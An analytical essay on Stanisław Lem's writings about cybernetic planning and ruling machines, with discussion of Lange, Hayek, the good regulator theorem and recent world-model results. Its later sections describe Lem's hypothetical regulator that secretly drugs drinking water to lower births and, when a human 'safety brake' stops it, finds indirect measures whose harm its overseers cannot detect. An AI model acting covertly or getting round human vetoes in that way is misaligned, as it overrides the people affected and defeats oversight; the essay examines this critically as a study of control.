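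This is a plausible account of how planning fails, but Lem did not test it. Majewski notes that he avoided specific historical examples, partly because he feared the censor and partly because abstract statements are hard to apply to particular cases. Philonous blames weak motives as well as long feedback loops, and nothing in the dialogue shows how much each contributes. He admits that after almost forty years a worker under capitalism still produced more than one under the new system. But he does not conclude that capitalism was better, because gas turbines were also less efficient than piston engines, yet experts still believed in them.

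### A scientifically designed society

The first edition's title listed fifteen subjects, including *maszyny do rządzenia*, or machines for governing, which closely matches Dubarle's phrase. Lem had reservations about such machines. In the sixth dialogue, Philonous attacks the belief that computers can do anything and says the main threat from artificial brains is that they could push people into thoughtless consumption. The hope at the end of the book depends on a new science, "cybernetic sociology", which Philonous admits did not yet exist.

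This science would start from requirements that people had chosen, since cybernetics cannot tell them what would make them happy. Philonous wants as much individual freedom and as much mutual dependence as possible. Researchers would express such requirements as measurable quantities, then search thousands of possible social structures for one that met them and stayed stable without force. The procedure resembles Ashby's intelligence amplifier, with the requirements as the test. Philonous considers public ownership of industry necessary but not sufficient, because it can be organised in many ways and only experiments can show which ones work.

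Experimenting on a society is harder than testing an engine because, as Philonous notes, the designers live inside the society they are building, its parts are people, and those who benefit from the old order will resist. The eighth dialogue adds, as Wiener had also seen, that freer people behave in more varied ways, which makes their society harder to predict and hold together. Philonous says that all repression aims to simplify society by reducing what individuals can do. A designer who wants both stability and freedom therefore has conflicting goals. Philonous is still confident at the end that "despite all disappointments, failures and tragic mistakes, people will build a better world." Seven years later, in *Summa Technologiae*, Lem rejected the idea of putting a machine in charge of that world.

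### Lange's computer and Hayek's objection

The Polish economist Oskar Lange (1904–1965) had a more practical hope for machines. He chaired the Economic Council attached to Poland's Council of Ministers from 1957 to 1963 and was president of the Polish Cybernetics Society, as Kowalik recounts in *La praxéologie économique d'Oskar Lange* (1966). Lange's posthumous essay "The Computer and the Market" (1967) returned to an argument from the 1930s.

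Economists had shown that a planner could in principle find the right prices by solving a system of simultaneous equations, one for each good. Friedrich Hayek and Lionel Robbins objected that nobody could solve thousands of them in practice. Lange answered at the time that planners didn't need to solve them. They could start with any set of prices, raise those of scarce goods, lower those of goods in surplus, and repeat until supply matched demand. *Oskar Lange and the Competitive Solution* (2014) uses Ludwig von Mises's term "quasi-market" for schemes of this kind.

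In the 1967 essay, Lange wrote that his answer would now be much simpler, because an electronic computer could solve the equations in less than a second. He described the market as a computing device from before the electronic age, a feedback mechanism that solves the equations slowly and may never settle. Each market correction also makes some people richer and others poorer, whereas a computer can test wrong prices internally without imposing them on anyone.

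But Lange did not want to abolish the market. He thought some economic processes might be too complex for any computer, or too expensive to compute. Socialist countries also already distributed consumer goods through markets, and planners would have to check the computer's forecasts against those markets. He thought the case for computers was strongest in long-term investment, where current prices are a poor guide because investment changes the conditions that produced them. For example, nobody wants television sets before there is a television industry. Planners could instead choose a goal, such as the largest increase in national income, and calculate the future prices that would go with it.

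Lange and Lem agreed that markets respond late and oscillate. Lange's computer removes the delay in calculating, but most of the delay Lem described is in collecting information and carrying out orders. The ministry with the bottle factory can already do its arithmetic in a moment. It makes mistakes because its figures are three weeks old, so a faster computer would not help.

Hayek raised a deeper objection in "The Use of Knowledge in Society" in 1945. Much of the knowledge an economy uses is about particular times and places, such as which machine is idle or which lorry is returning half empty. It is scattered among millions of people, and much of it never becomes a statistic that anyone could send to a planner. Prices let people act on one another's knowledge without anyone collecting it. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users economise without knowing whether a mine has closed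 or someone has found a new use for the metal.

This argument is a good reply to the claim that a computer could do all the market's work, because the equations need numbers that may not exist until people trade. It is weaker against Lange's more modest proposal to use computers for long-term investment, for which he thought current prices were a poor guide anyway. Lem's diagnosis is close to Hayek's, since both valued local responses that need no central decision. But Lem thought the problem was that the feedback loops were too long and the centre was overloaded, which a better design might correct. He wanted to restore local responses under public ownership. In the early 1970s, Chile's socialist government tried to shorten such delays in reporting.

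### Lem's second thoughts

For the second edition in 1972, Lem left the dialogues unchanged and added a preface and four essays. In the preface, he calls the book a testimony to the almost boundless optimism that cybernetics had inspired in him and others. He admits he was naive and observes that every scientific revolution makes people expect knowledge to grow in a straight line from then on. Cybernetics had not reunited the sciences and the humanities, and computers had not become the equals of people, although they had become indispensable in managing the world economy. He thinks the disappointment that follows such hopes is usually mistaken too.

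Lem reviewed the failed predictions in the essay "Lost Illusions". Peter Butko, who translated *Dialogues* into Slovak and later into English, writes in his foreword that another essay, "Applied Cybernetics", extends the seventh dialogue and focuses on the social and economic distortions of a centrally run society. Lem included it because he thought the book's second half had aged better than the first. In a later interview that Majewski cites, he judged the book's optimism more harshly, finding "an excessive hope and faith in cybernetics".

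Lem remained confident in his criticism of planning. In a note on Lem.pl, forty-six years after writing the book, he mentioned the collapse of the communist command economy in connection with the book's many fulfilled prophecies. This gives Philonous somewhat too much credit, because he explained why such an economy would work badly but also how force could keep an unstable system going for a long time.

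## Why no one would understand a regulator of society

The ministries in *Dialogues* failed because too much information reached too few people, and reached them late. A machine might take in more than a ministry can. In the fourth chapter of *Summa Technologiae*, Lem considered what such a machine would have to be like and concluded that nobody would understand it, not even its builders. He makes the case in two consecutive sections, "The Intelligence Amplifier" and "The Black Box", mostly through examples. In order, the steps are:

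1. Only a very complex regulator can cope with a very complex system, and a society is a very complex system.
2. A program written in advance limits a machine to what the program's author foresaw.
3. The builders must therefore obtain the regulator without a blueprint, perhaps from living cells or chemical solutions.
4. Nobody will then know the mathematical function that links the regulator's inputs to its outputs.

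### The jumper, the centipede and the ciliates

The claim about programs comes from Ashby's intelligence amplifier. Lem reckoned that if it multiplied intelligence as much as industrial machinery multiplies physical strength, it would have an IQ of about 10,000. That figure means little, because an IQ score only places a person relative to other people. The builder has to make something cleverer than himself, but any plan of action he writes for it limits its intelligence. Lem compares this to lifting oneself by one's own hair. He thinks the paradox arises only if the builder needs a theory before he starts. The builder could instead treat the amplifier as a black box and judge it by its answers.

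Lem's main example is a man who wants to cross a ditch. A conventional engineer would first measure gravity, the strength of his muscles and the control processes in his cerebellum. An unorthodox one simply jumps, and if he lands on the other side, he has solved the problem. His brain has done the equivalent of a long calculation, but he cannot write it down, because different parts of the brain control jumping and handle symbols. Lem wanted the amplifier to work in the same "naïve" way. He also retells a story in which someone asks a centipede how it knows which leg to lift after the eighty-ninth. The centipede stops to think, can no longer walk, and starves.

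Both examples show that a performer can do something without knowing how, but not that nobody can know how. A specialist in biomechanics can write equations for a jump she could never make, and zoologists study how centipedes walk. The human brain is a better example, because everyone uses one and nobody fully understands it. Evolution produced it without a blueprint, but only through an enormous amount of trial and error. Lem admits that engineers cannot wait that long and that he does not know how they should begin. Unlike the builder of an economic regulator, the jumper also sees at once whether he has crossed the ditch, and he can usually try again if he falls in.

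Lem describes a colony of ciliates, single-celled organisms that swim by beating tiny hairs, to show that people can build with parts they do not understand. An experimenter feeds the ciliates powdered iron and moves them with a magnet. The magnetic field is the input and the ciliates' movement is the output, although nobody could draw a diagram of a single ciliate. Lem writes, "It has been done!", but he was probably thinking of Beer's experiment with *Daphnia*, which never regulated anything. Having an input and an output is not much of an achievement, since even simple objects such as a bucket of water have both. Lem concedes that such trials had not led to a breakthrough.

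### Knowledge spread over many people

People once understood both what their tools did and how they worked, as with a hammer or a bow. The division of labour then separated the people who use a lift from those who operate it and those who know its design. No one person understands every device, but according to Lem society as a whole does, because its members' partial knowledge adds up. Cybernetics would produce things that even society as a whole would not understand.

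When *Summa Technologiae* came out, society had long depended on things it knew only by their results, though it had not yet put one in charge of an industry. Brewers relied on yeast for thousands of years before anyone knew what it was. Aspirin had by then been on sale for 65 years and chemists could draw its molecule, but nobody knew how it relieved pain until the pharmacologist John Vane worked out the main mechanism in 1971.

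Lem's account of ordinary technology also exposes a gap in his argument. If many people can jointly understand an airliner that none of them understands alone, they might do the same with a regulator of society, however complex it is. The box with forty switches and one lamp would take about 35,000 years to test. But if it were really eight separate boxes, each with five switches and its own lamp, and the experimenters knew this, eight people could test one box each and finish in about half a minute.

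Studying a machine part by part works only if the parts affect one another in a few known ways. Even if every official between the bottle factory and the ministry understands his own job perfectly, the delay between them will still make the warehouse swing between shortage and surplus. One equation was enough to explain those swings. But eight parts form 28 pairs that might interact, and 800 parts form 319,600. Designers can keep the connections few if they draw up the machine themselves, but a machine obtained without a blueprint may not divide into parts that people can study separately.

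### Modest aims

Lem treats it as known that a very complex system needs a very complex regulator. This is a loose version of the law of requisite variety, which concerns disturbances to the quantities somebody has chosen to keep steady, and how steady they must be, rather than the complexity of the whole society. The bottle factory's manager needed eight production speeds to keep his stock exactly constant, but two are enough if the owner accepts weekly changes of up to 200 crates.

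Feedback further reduces the information a regulator needs. Richard Kennaway, commenting on the LessWrong post *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, points out that a room thermostat doesn't need information about how much heat the boiler delivers, and would work just as well with a boiler twice as powerful. It also needs no information about the people in the room or the thickness of the walls, because it responds to the temperature that all these factors produce together.

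Some economic regulators are nearly as simple. Unemployment benefit pays out more when people lose their jobs, which supports spending in a slump without anyone forecasting it. This is a small part of the task that Philonous assigned to the Keynesian state. The rule takes up a few pages of law that anyone can read.

Lem had bigger tasks in mind, such as coordinating transport or the production and circulation of goods. His premise is reasonable for a machine that has to keep many quantities within narrow limits despite many kinds of disturbance. But such a machine must be complex partly because of what people have asked it to do, and they could ask for less.

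### What Lem meant by an algorithm

Lem uses "algorithm" to mean "a ready-made program that predicts everything in advance", which is narrower than the usual sense of any finite step-by-step procedure. In his example, an engineer designs a bridge on paper before building it in steel, and can describe every stage beforehand. Lem says that very complex systems such as brains and societies have no algorithm in this sense, because they may behave differently when the same situation occurs twice.

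Lem's observation shows that an outsider cannot predict a society from its visible circumstances. It does not show whether the society follows rules. Hidden memory can cause this unpredictability, as it did with the cringing dog that Ashby described, but a program that stores a record of its past or draws a random number is still a program.

A person can also write a program without foreseeing what the machine will do. The ordering device at the bottle factory follows one rule, to make 2,000 crates plus half the shortage. As the stock varies between nothing and 5,000 crates, this rule yields about 2,500 different orders, and its author need not have thought about any of them. Samuel's checkers program is a stronger case, because it found its own weights and learned to beat him.

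Lem gives a more striking example a few pages earlier. He imagines telling an engineer that a microscopic formula constructed a device with eight trillion elements. The engineer calls this impossible, but the device is a person and the formula is in the head of a human sperm. Lem exaggerates, since a sperm carries only half of a person's genes and the egg and the mother's body supply everything else, but the instructions are still tiny compared with the person who grows from them.

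These examples refute Lem's premise about programs but make his conclusion more likely. If someone can write a short procedure that he fully understands and get from it a machine that he doesn't, then builders need only a learning procedure, a test and enough time, rather than ponds or colloids. Builders of neural networks later took this route.

### "It will not be necessary"

Lem writes that the designer will not know the function that links inputs to outputs. It might be possible to find out, but above all "it will not be necessary", because the designer's task is finished once the box regulates what it is meant to. People likewise evolved the ability to think without knowing how they do it, because this knowledge did not help them survive. Lem adds that if people want the knowledge for reasons of their own, they must acquire it themselves.

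The claim is therefore partly about incentives. Whether an explanation is necessary depends on who is asking, and a worker the box has dismissed may want one more than its designer does. Lem may also have been too optimistic that people could find out how the box works. Tests alone cannot settle how a box with an unknown amount of memory behaves, so investigators would have to open it. Even then, they might see every part without understanding the machine, as the case of aspirin shows.

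### The good regulator theorem

Six years after *Summa Technologiae*, Ashby and Roger Conant, an engineer at the University of Illinois, published a theorem that seems to offer a way to understand such a regulator. Their paper's title states the theorem, that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. If so, a good regulator of society would be a model of society, and people might be able to read the model even if they could not follow how the machine worked.

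Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, suppose that a system is in some state *s*, with a fixed probability for each state. A regulator gives a response *r*, and the two together determine an outcome *z*. The regulator is successful if the outcomes are as concentrated as possible. The measure of this is the entropy of the outcomes,

*H* = −Σ *p*(*z*) log *p*(*z*),

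which is zero if the same outcome always occurs and rises as the outcomes spread out.

Suppose the eight levels of orders at the bottle factory are equally likely. The manager runs the lines slowly when orders are 1,300 crates or fewer and fast when they are higher. This gives four equally likely changes in stock, or two bits of entropy, the lowest he can achieve. Now suppose he tosses a coin to choose the speed whenever orders are 1,000. The stock then sometimes rises by 200 crates and sometimes by 600, and the entropy goes up to 2.2 bits. A rise of 200 is more common overall than a rise of 600, because it also occurs when orders are 1,400. If he always chooses the slow speed, he eliminates the rarer result and makes the more common one more likely. Shifting probability from a rarer result to a more common one in this way always lowers entropy.

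An optimal regulator therefore never chooses at random between responses that lead to different outcomes. It could still choose at random between two responses that lead to the same outcome, but Conant and Ashby call this unnecessarily complex and rule it out. The simplest optimal regulator gives exactly one response *r* to each state *s* of the system, so *r* = *h*(*s*) for some function *h*. This is all they proved, and they call the regulator a model because its actions are those of the system "as seen through a mapping".

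In this sense, the manager's model of his customers consists of knowing whether orders are above 1,300. It could contain even less. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out that the function may assign the same action to every state. If the slow speed were best for all orders, a manager who always ran the lines slowly would pass the test without looking at an order book. Concentrated outcomes need not be good either. *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* cites Daniel Scholten's example of a thermostat that reliably keeps a room at 350°F.

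Conant and Ashby stated that their theorem covers only the simplest regulators, but they also wrote that it made model-building "compulsory" and gave brain science a theoretical foundation. Others have since cited the theorem as proof that a good regulator must contain a working replica of the system and use it to predict what the system will do. The researcher John Wentworth said the paper had perhaps "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen on a math paper".

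Writers also disagree about whether the theorem covers ordinary feedback. In the proof, the regulator's response depends directly on the state of the system, whereas a thermostat senses only the room temperature it is trying to control. Kennaway concludes that the theorem doesn't apply to thermostats or any similar controller, while others reply that each moment can be treated as a separate round. Conant and Ashby thought their result covered both cases, but they considered control by error "primitive", because something has to go wrong before the regulator acts. They describe a cow in an icy wind whose skin detects the cold, so its body produces more heat before its blood cools.

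Researchers have since proved better versions by adding conditions or by changing what counts as a model. Under the internal model principle, which control engineers proved for linear systems in the 1970s, a controller that perfectly cancels a class of disturbances must contain a copy of the process that generates them, as Ruffini (2025) explains in *The Algorithmic Regulator*. The bottle factory's device would need its own yearly cycle to cancel a seasonal swing in orders exactly, but it wouldn't need a model of why customers buy more in summer. Ruffini's own theorem is that the more a regulator simplifies the world's output, the more likely the regulator and the world are to have information in common.

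*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves that an observer can interpret any good regulator as having beliefs about its environment that it updates consistently. The beliefs may be trivial, and another observer might attribute different ones. This result makes the claim in the 1970 paper's title defensible, but it does little to help someone learn about society by looking inside its regulator.

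Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, found that a regulator must build a model if it has to compress its observations into a limited memory before it knows which task it will face. Similarly, a clerk who must reduce a year's order books to one page, without knowing what the owner will ask, has to keep whatever might matter to any possible question.

### What a capable agent must know

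A result from Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind also depends on having many tasks. They study agents, systems that choose actions to reach goals, and define a world model as an estimate of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. They prove that any agent with some competence at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must encode such a model in its choices. Their proof is a method for extracting the model from those choices without looking inside the agent.

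Suppose an agent operates a worn press that makes a sound casting three times in ten. An outsider offers the agent two goals for the next 100 castings, either at most *r* sound ones or more than *r*, and the agent must signal its choice before it starts. About 30 sound castings are likely, so a competent agent chooses "more than *r*" if *r* is 10 and "at most *r*" if *r* is 60. The outsider raises *r* one step at a time, finds that the choice switches at about 30, and so learns how reliable the press is.

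If *p* is the true probability, *n* the largest number of steps in the goals and δ the largest proportion by which the agent falls short of the best possible success rate, the error in the estimate is at most

√(2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

For an agent at least half as successful as the best possible one, goals of up to 101 steps reveal a probability of 0.3 to within about 0.09, and goals of up to 10,001 steps reveal it to within 0.01. Richens and colleagues tried a version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions, but the average error still fell as they mastered longer goals.

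An agent that pursues only immediate results doesn't need a world model. It has to know which action is most likely to work next, but not how likely, so no one can work out the exact probabilities from its choices. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for agents that do well on average, including some that choose partly at random or see only part of their environment. They must keep track of the distinctions that their tasks test, but no theorem can show that they must keep track of others. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) also allows randomness and incomplete observation, and requires competence at far fewer goals than the original theorem.

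These models may have large gaps. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that an imperfect agent that responds only to the present state will do arbitrarily badly at some sufficiently long goal, compared with the best possible agent. It can succeed at other goals if it models a few critical steps accurately, even if its model of everything it does not rely on is completely wrong. This supports the objection about modest aims, because a regulator that only has to keep a warehouse stocked can lack an accurate model of nearly everything about the society around it.

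A regulator with wide and long-term aims would be less mysterious than Lem supposed, if the theorems applied to it. Anyone who could question it about enough goals could recover its estimates of how the economy responds to each measure. They still wouldn't learn how it reaches its decisions, because Richens and colleagues note that they prove only that the model exists, not how the agent uses it. The number of questions needed would also be an obstacle. Their test environment has 2,000 probabilities to estimate, whereas an economy described by just forty yes-or-no facts has about 1.1 trillion states. The proofs also assume that the rules of the environment never change and that the agent can get from any state to any other. Neither is true of a country, because its rules change over time, as Dubarle noted, and nobody can restore the state of affairs before a reform.

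### The claim that survives

Lem's claim that no one would understand a regulator of society holds under some conditions. Suppose people want a single machine to keep many quantities steady for years, in circumstances its builders cannot list in advance. The practical way to get one is a procedure that tries many machines, or many settings of one machine, and keeps whatever gives good results. The builders will understand the procedure and the test, but they will understand the machine only if they study it afterwards, and if the results are good, their employer may see no reason to pay for the study. Lem did not show that every successful regulator must be incomprehensible. Governments that want to keep a few quantities within wide limits can use rules that citizens can read, and engineers can build fairly large systems from parts that different people understand.

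## What happens when a black box runs the economy

In the three sections of *Summa Technologiae* that follow "The Black Box", Lem imagines a regulator nobody understands running a steel company, then a more powerful one running a whole economy, and finally explains why he would not want either to rule.

### The steel mill and its board

Hancock (2024) recounts in *Spontaneity and Control* that when Beer presented his automatic steel company in Illinois, a doctor in the audience protested, "Your brain, it seems, has no religion," and asked whether it wanted to be good or evil. Lem, who took Beer for an American, seems to have this exchange in mind when he mentions experts who found "religion" missing from the plan. Beer had modelled the company on a living organism, whose only measure of value is its own survival, if necessary at the expense of others. Biologists do not call a predator wicked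 for being hungry, but Lem asks whether a steel mill built on the same principle may devour its competitors. He also asks what the mill should do if new technology made steel unnecessary. It could survive by switching to plastic, but the aim of survival does not settle whether it should make the most profitable product or the most useful one.

Beer left such questions to the board of directors above the machine. Lem thinks this only appears to remove the moral choices from the machine. If the best organisation of the mill requires fewer workers or lower pay, the machine will dismiss people or cut wages. The directors may never consider the dismissals separately, because they approved only the general target that led to them.

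The board could insist that the machine consult a manager before it does anything with moral consequences, such as bankrupting a competitor. But that would defeat the purpose of the plan, which was for the mill to regulate itself. The machine also has no way to identify which decisions to refer, because it receives the prices of coal and ore, wages and the demand for steel, and nothing in these figures marks any of its orders as harmful. Beer had told his audience in Illinois that the control assembly "is a black box, and it needs no designing". For Lem, this means that nobody can question it at each stage about the social effects of its actions.

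If the directors give the machine wide powers instead, it will compete with other companies' machines. One of them may perform its task so well that it bankrupts all its competitors and the national economy collapses. Lem does not explain how the bankruptcies would lead to the collapse, although *Dialogues* suggests one way: workers who lose their jobs buy less, so demand falls elsewhere. Human managers also ruin their competitors, and Lem admits that they often cannot foresee the distant results of their decisions, but a court or a newspaper can ask them what they knew.

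Lem argues that a machine programmed to consider the workers' interests would be a different machine and a less efficient producer. A company that installed it alone would be at a disadvantage, so the law would have to bind every producer. Even then, a mill that cannot cut wages may shift the harm to its competitors or to steelmakers abroad by putting more pressure on them. Lem calls the rules at the core of such a program its "axiomatic kernel" and compares morality to geometry, in which people choose the axioms and the rest follows by logic. A machine can obey all the axioms and still hurt people they don't mention.

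### A regulator for the regulators

A more powerful machine, which Lem calls the "Regulator of the Highest Kind", might keep the companies' machines in order. It would impose labour law on them, make them deal fairly with competitors and work to eliminate unemployment. It would rule over machines, not people. Lem calls this arrangement electrocracy. He considers it possible in theory but expects a great many "inconveniences" in practice, a word he admits is a euphemism.

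The machine would have to learn its job, because Lem says nobody can build an economic ruler that foresees all the consequences of its decisions from the start. It would improve by making mistakes, and might lead the country into a series of terrible crises before leading it out again. Samuel's checkers program harmed nobody when it lost games while learning, but an economic regulator's mistakes would put people out of work.

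The machine might also report that its instructions conflict. It may be unable to automate production profitably and reduce unemployment at the same time unless somebody pays to retrain the workers who lose their jobs. This would be useful to know, but people would then have to decide which aim should take priority, and the machine was supposed to make such decisions for them.

Lem's main worry is that the machine would always act on partial knowledge. Even if it accumulated far more knowledge than all the economists of capitalism combined, it might respond to a new danger in a way that shocked everyone, including its designers.

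### The drinking water

After many swings, the economy in Lem's example has settled at a high standard of living. The machine's forecasting part then calculates that the population is growing faster than the means to satisfy its needs. At the present birth rate, the standard of living will begin to fall, perhaps next year or in thirty years.

Many people had this fear when Lem was writing. Heinz von Foerster, who had organised the Illinois symposium, caused a stir in the press with a 1960 article in *Science* about unchecked population growth, according to *"Nerve center" of the cybernetic world*. His formula predicted that the world's population would approach infinity on 13 November 2026. The rate of growth began to fall around the end of the 1960s, so a regulator using the formula would have acted on a false alarm.

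The machine in the example also receives information about a chemical that is harmless to health but slows ovulation. Women who take it regularly can conceive on only a few days a year instead of more than a hundred. The machine decides to add tiny doses to the country's drinking water. It has to keep this secret, because otherwise people would drink from rivers and wells and the birth rate would recover. Lem calls government by hidden measures cryptocracy. It can arise without malice because, as Dubarle had noticed, people change their behaviour when they learn what a planner expects of them, so a regulator that selects measures only for effectiveness will often choose secret ones.

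Lem does not oppose all limits on births. In a note to the same chapter, he attacks the physicist Freeman Dyson's idea that every civilisation must eventually build a shell around its sun, partly to make room for its growing population. Lem finds it hard to see why the freedom to reproduce should remain intact if it destroys other freedoms. In the example, he objects to the machine settling the matter without the people concerned.

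He therefore adds two safeguards. The program requires the machine to publish every change before making it, and a human advisory body can apply a "safety brake". The advisers learn about the chemical and stop the plan.

### The two medicines

If the advisers stop the machine two or three times, it will probably develop a new strategy. It may lead people to marry later or give small families economic advantages. If births still do not fall far enough, it will turn to more indirect methods.

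Lem imagines a medicine that prevents tooth decay but also causes a genetic mutation. The mutation reduces fertility only when combined with a second mutation, which comes from an older medicine that men take against baldness. The machine encourages people to use the tooth medicine. In time both mutations become common, they occur together more often, and fewer children are born.

Some invented figures show why such an effect is hard to find. Suppose, for simplicity, that the medicines act directly on each couple, without inheritance, and that partners choose their medicines independently. If 5% of women take the tooth medicine and 40% of men take the baldness medicine, the combination occurs in 2% of couples. If the share of women rises to 40%, it occurs in 16% (0.4 × 0.4). Yet a trial of either medicine among people whose partners do not take the other will show no effect on fertility.

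The machine searches millions of social statistics for quantities that rise and fall together, and it has no information about genes or mutations. It finds that population growth falls as more people use the tooth medicine, and it reports this to the advisers. Their scientists test the medicine on animals, without also giving them a baldness treatment, and report that it does not reduce fertility. The machine has deceived no one, since it published the correlation, but it goes on using that correlation without any information about its cause. Lem thought the story primitive but not improbable, and he pointed to thalidomide, a sedative that went on sale in West Germany in 1957. In 1961 doctors recognised that it caused severe malformations in the children of women who took it during pregnancy. Rats and mice are largely insensitive to this effect.

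The scientists in the example could have found the problem by running a long enough trial among ordinary women, because 40% of the women's partners (an invented figure) would have been taking the baldness medicine. In Lem's own version, the trial might have to last for generations, because the mutations have to spread through the population first.

The advisers could also have questioned the machine, using a method like the one Richens and colleagues devised for capable agents. They could ask which measures it would choose if its goal were to raise the number of births, without letting it carry them out. If it chose to discourage the tooth medicine, they would know that it treats the medicine as a means of reducing births, even though neither they nor the machine could explain this effect. But they would have to think to ask about births, and in other cases they might not know what to ask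 about.

Lem adds that a machine that brings prosperity and low unemployment might turn out, after a hundred years, to have also given every sixth child a short tail or caused a general decline in intelligence. The tail would be an accident, but the decline in intelligence would follow from the machine's task, because intelligent people make a society harder to regulate and the machine would favour whatever reduced their number. Wiener had warned of a ruler who makes people more alike so that a machine can govern them, but in Lem's example people can become more alike without anyone intending it.

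### The brake

Few of the machine's measures would be as plainly objectionable as a drug in the water supply. In most cases, Lem writes, the advisers would not know whether to apply the brake. If they applied it too often, the machine would no longer regulate anything and society would fall into chaos.

In another invented example of this problem, the machine proposes 10,000 measures, of which 10 are harmful. The advisers recognise half of the harmful ones but wrongly stop 5% of the harmless ones, so they stop 5 harmful measures and about 500 harmless ones. The table also shows the results if they make fewer false alarms but still catch half of the harmful measures.

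| False alarms among harmless measures | Harmless measures stopped | Harmful measures stopped | Share of stops that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 500 | 5 | 1% |
| 1% | about 100 | 5 | 5% |
| 0.1% | about 10 | 5 | 33% |

Stopping 500 harmless measures may be worthwhile if the five harmful ones would have been disasters. But the advisers would see that 99 of every 100 interventions had been mistakes, and they would probably use the brake less.

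The machine also keeps looking for a way to reach its goal. Ashby's intelligence amplifier generates possibilities and discards those that fail a test, and the brake is in effect one more test. Suppose the advisers have an even chance of recognising each harmful measure, and the machine proposes a different one whenever they stop it. They stop three in a row only one time in eight, so seven times in eight a harmful measure gets through by the third attempt. The measures that get through are those whose harm the advisers cannot recognise. This is how the machine in Lem's story moves from the water supply, which anyone would object to, to a medicine for teeth.

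Lem also asks whose interests the advisers would represent. In the United States, he writes, they would have prevented free health care and a pension system. He compares President Kennedy to the machine that proposed these measures and Congress to the brake. The comparison is loose, because public pensions dated from the 1930s and Kennedy's plan was health insurance for older people. The Senate rejected it in 1962, and Congress passed a broader version in 1965. Still, the example shows that people can also do harm by blocking a measure, and that the right to block measures gives power to those who have it.

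### Three reasons against a ruling machine

In "Cybernetics and Sociology", Lem gives three reasons why the machine fails as a regulator of society. One concerns the difference between regulating an existing society and regulating one that researchers have designed. A regulator cannot suspend the laws by which an existing system works, any more than evolution can produce a whale as agile as a flea. It can only choose among the states possible for that system, and the people in it may reject its choice. Lem asks how the owners of Beer's steel mill would react if its machine chose to halve their profits or nationalise the mill to keep the system stable. If they declare private ownership untouchable, the machine has fewer measures left and may be able to maintain stability only by force. Lem compares this to holding up a collapsing building with iron clamps, much as the man in *Dialogues* braces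 the walls around his steam engine.

The law of requisite variety supports part of this argument, since a regulator with fewer permitted responses has to allow more variation in the results. But a society can accept that variation, and many countries have put up with booms and slumps without becoming dictatorships. Lem goes much further and says, without offering evidence, that tyranny, absolutism and fascism came about in this way.

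Another reason is that a regulator needs the parts of a system to know only what is essential for their own work. This works for machines and living tissues, but people also want to know about the society as a whole. Because Lem expects the machine to tend towards cryptocracy, he concludes that a society should not use one to keep itself stable. Designing a society from the beginning to suit its regulator would not solve the problem. Its goals would agree with the machine's at first, but a society's goals change and might later conflict with the machine's.

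Lem's remaining reason is that a society can change itself far more radically than an organism or even all of biological evolution can. People can reform one part of their economy or replace the whole system. A machine that regulates capitalism will keep it capitalist, while one with the power to replace capitalism would be making a choice that people want to make for themselves. They also want to choose their society's goals, such as whether to explore space or redesign the human body. Lem concludes that having machines regulate social systems is "possible yet undesirable."

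The arguments about information and choice do not depend on the machine making mistakes. A machine that never harmed anyone would still govern people who had no say in its goals. This makes Lem's rejection stronger than his example, which a critic might dismiss as far-fetched. It also means that the rejection rests on a value that someone who cares more about prosperity than about taking part in decisions may not share. Majewski sees traits of a "utopian liberalism" in Lem's view of humanity, which assumes that people are rational. Lem would need this assumption to argue that people will decide well, but not to make the more modest claim that they want to decide.

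### Governments without machines

Human governments also act on partial knowledge. Lem acknowledges this in the next section of his book, where he argues that every regulator, from a single cell to a human being, has to treat incomplete information as if it were complete, because a creature that waited for certainty could not go on living.

Markets raise a similar difficulty. Hayek heard Beer's talk in Illinois, and Beer wrote in his diary that Hayek had found the approach a revelation. Hancock argues that Hayek, a defender of free markets, and Beer, a socialist, agreed that nobody can fully understand the forces that order an economy. If they were right, people already live with a regulator that no one fully understands. A fall in the price of steel can put thousands of people out of work, though nobody decided to dismiss them in particular. Lem's criticism of the steel mill's machine therefore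 partly applies to the market where the mill sells its steel.

Human governments also hide measures, but their ministers know they are doing it. An official can reveal the secret, a court can demand the documents, and voters can remove the people responsible. In the case of the two medicines, nobody is knowingly hiding anything, so there is no secret to reveal.

People have also caused harm of this kind without knowing its full extent. Oil companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s, but researchers did not produce strong evidence until the 1970s that even fairly low exposure damages children's intelligence. The companies added lead because it made engines run better, and the damage to children did not help them sell petrol. But Lem's machine would promote the tooth medicine because of its effect on births. A regulator that searches for any correlation it can use is more likely to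 find such effects than a company that comes across them by accident, and making them larger would help it meet its goals.

Another objection is that the example assumes a machine with one fixed goal, to keep the standard of living high and stable. Its builders could also tell it to protect people's ability to have children, and it would then have to avoid the tooth medicine once its own records linked the medicine to fewer births. Lem would answer that nobody can list in advance everything that needs protection, and hardly anyone would think of including tails. This is a good reply if the list is final, but a weaker one if people can add to the list when something goes wrong, as parliaments amend laws. They would still have to notice the harm and trace it to the machine, and some harms, such as an inherited mutation, would remain after they corrected the program.

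Lem's machine also oddly combines more knowledge than all economists together with no understanding of what causes the correlations it uses. A machine that did understand genes could have warned the advisers that the two medicines would reduce fertility, and the duty to publish would then have been a much better safeguard. But it could also have concealed what it knew. Lem leaves this possibility aside when he insists that the machine is no "electronic Satan", because he wants to show that honest machines can be dangerous.

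### The uses that remain

Lem would still let machines solve individual economic and administrative tasks and let researchers use them to simulate social processes. He wanted a "cybernetic sociology", the science that Philonous had hoped for in *Dialogues*, rather than a theory of how to build ruling machines. Its researchers would study how a custom or ritual keeps a society stable by limiting people's behaviour, and would largely ignore what it means to those who practise it. Lem believed that most societies, especially early ones, had imposed far more restrictions than stability required. He thought too few would also be harmful, so each society must have some best level. Increasingly complex models could bring researchers closer to a final formula for society, but he did not expect anyone to find one, because too many factors matter. Black boxes would serve researchers as "an experimental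 training ground", but people would always decide and plan what to do.

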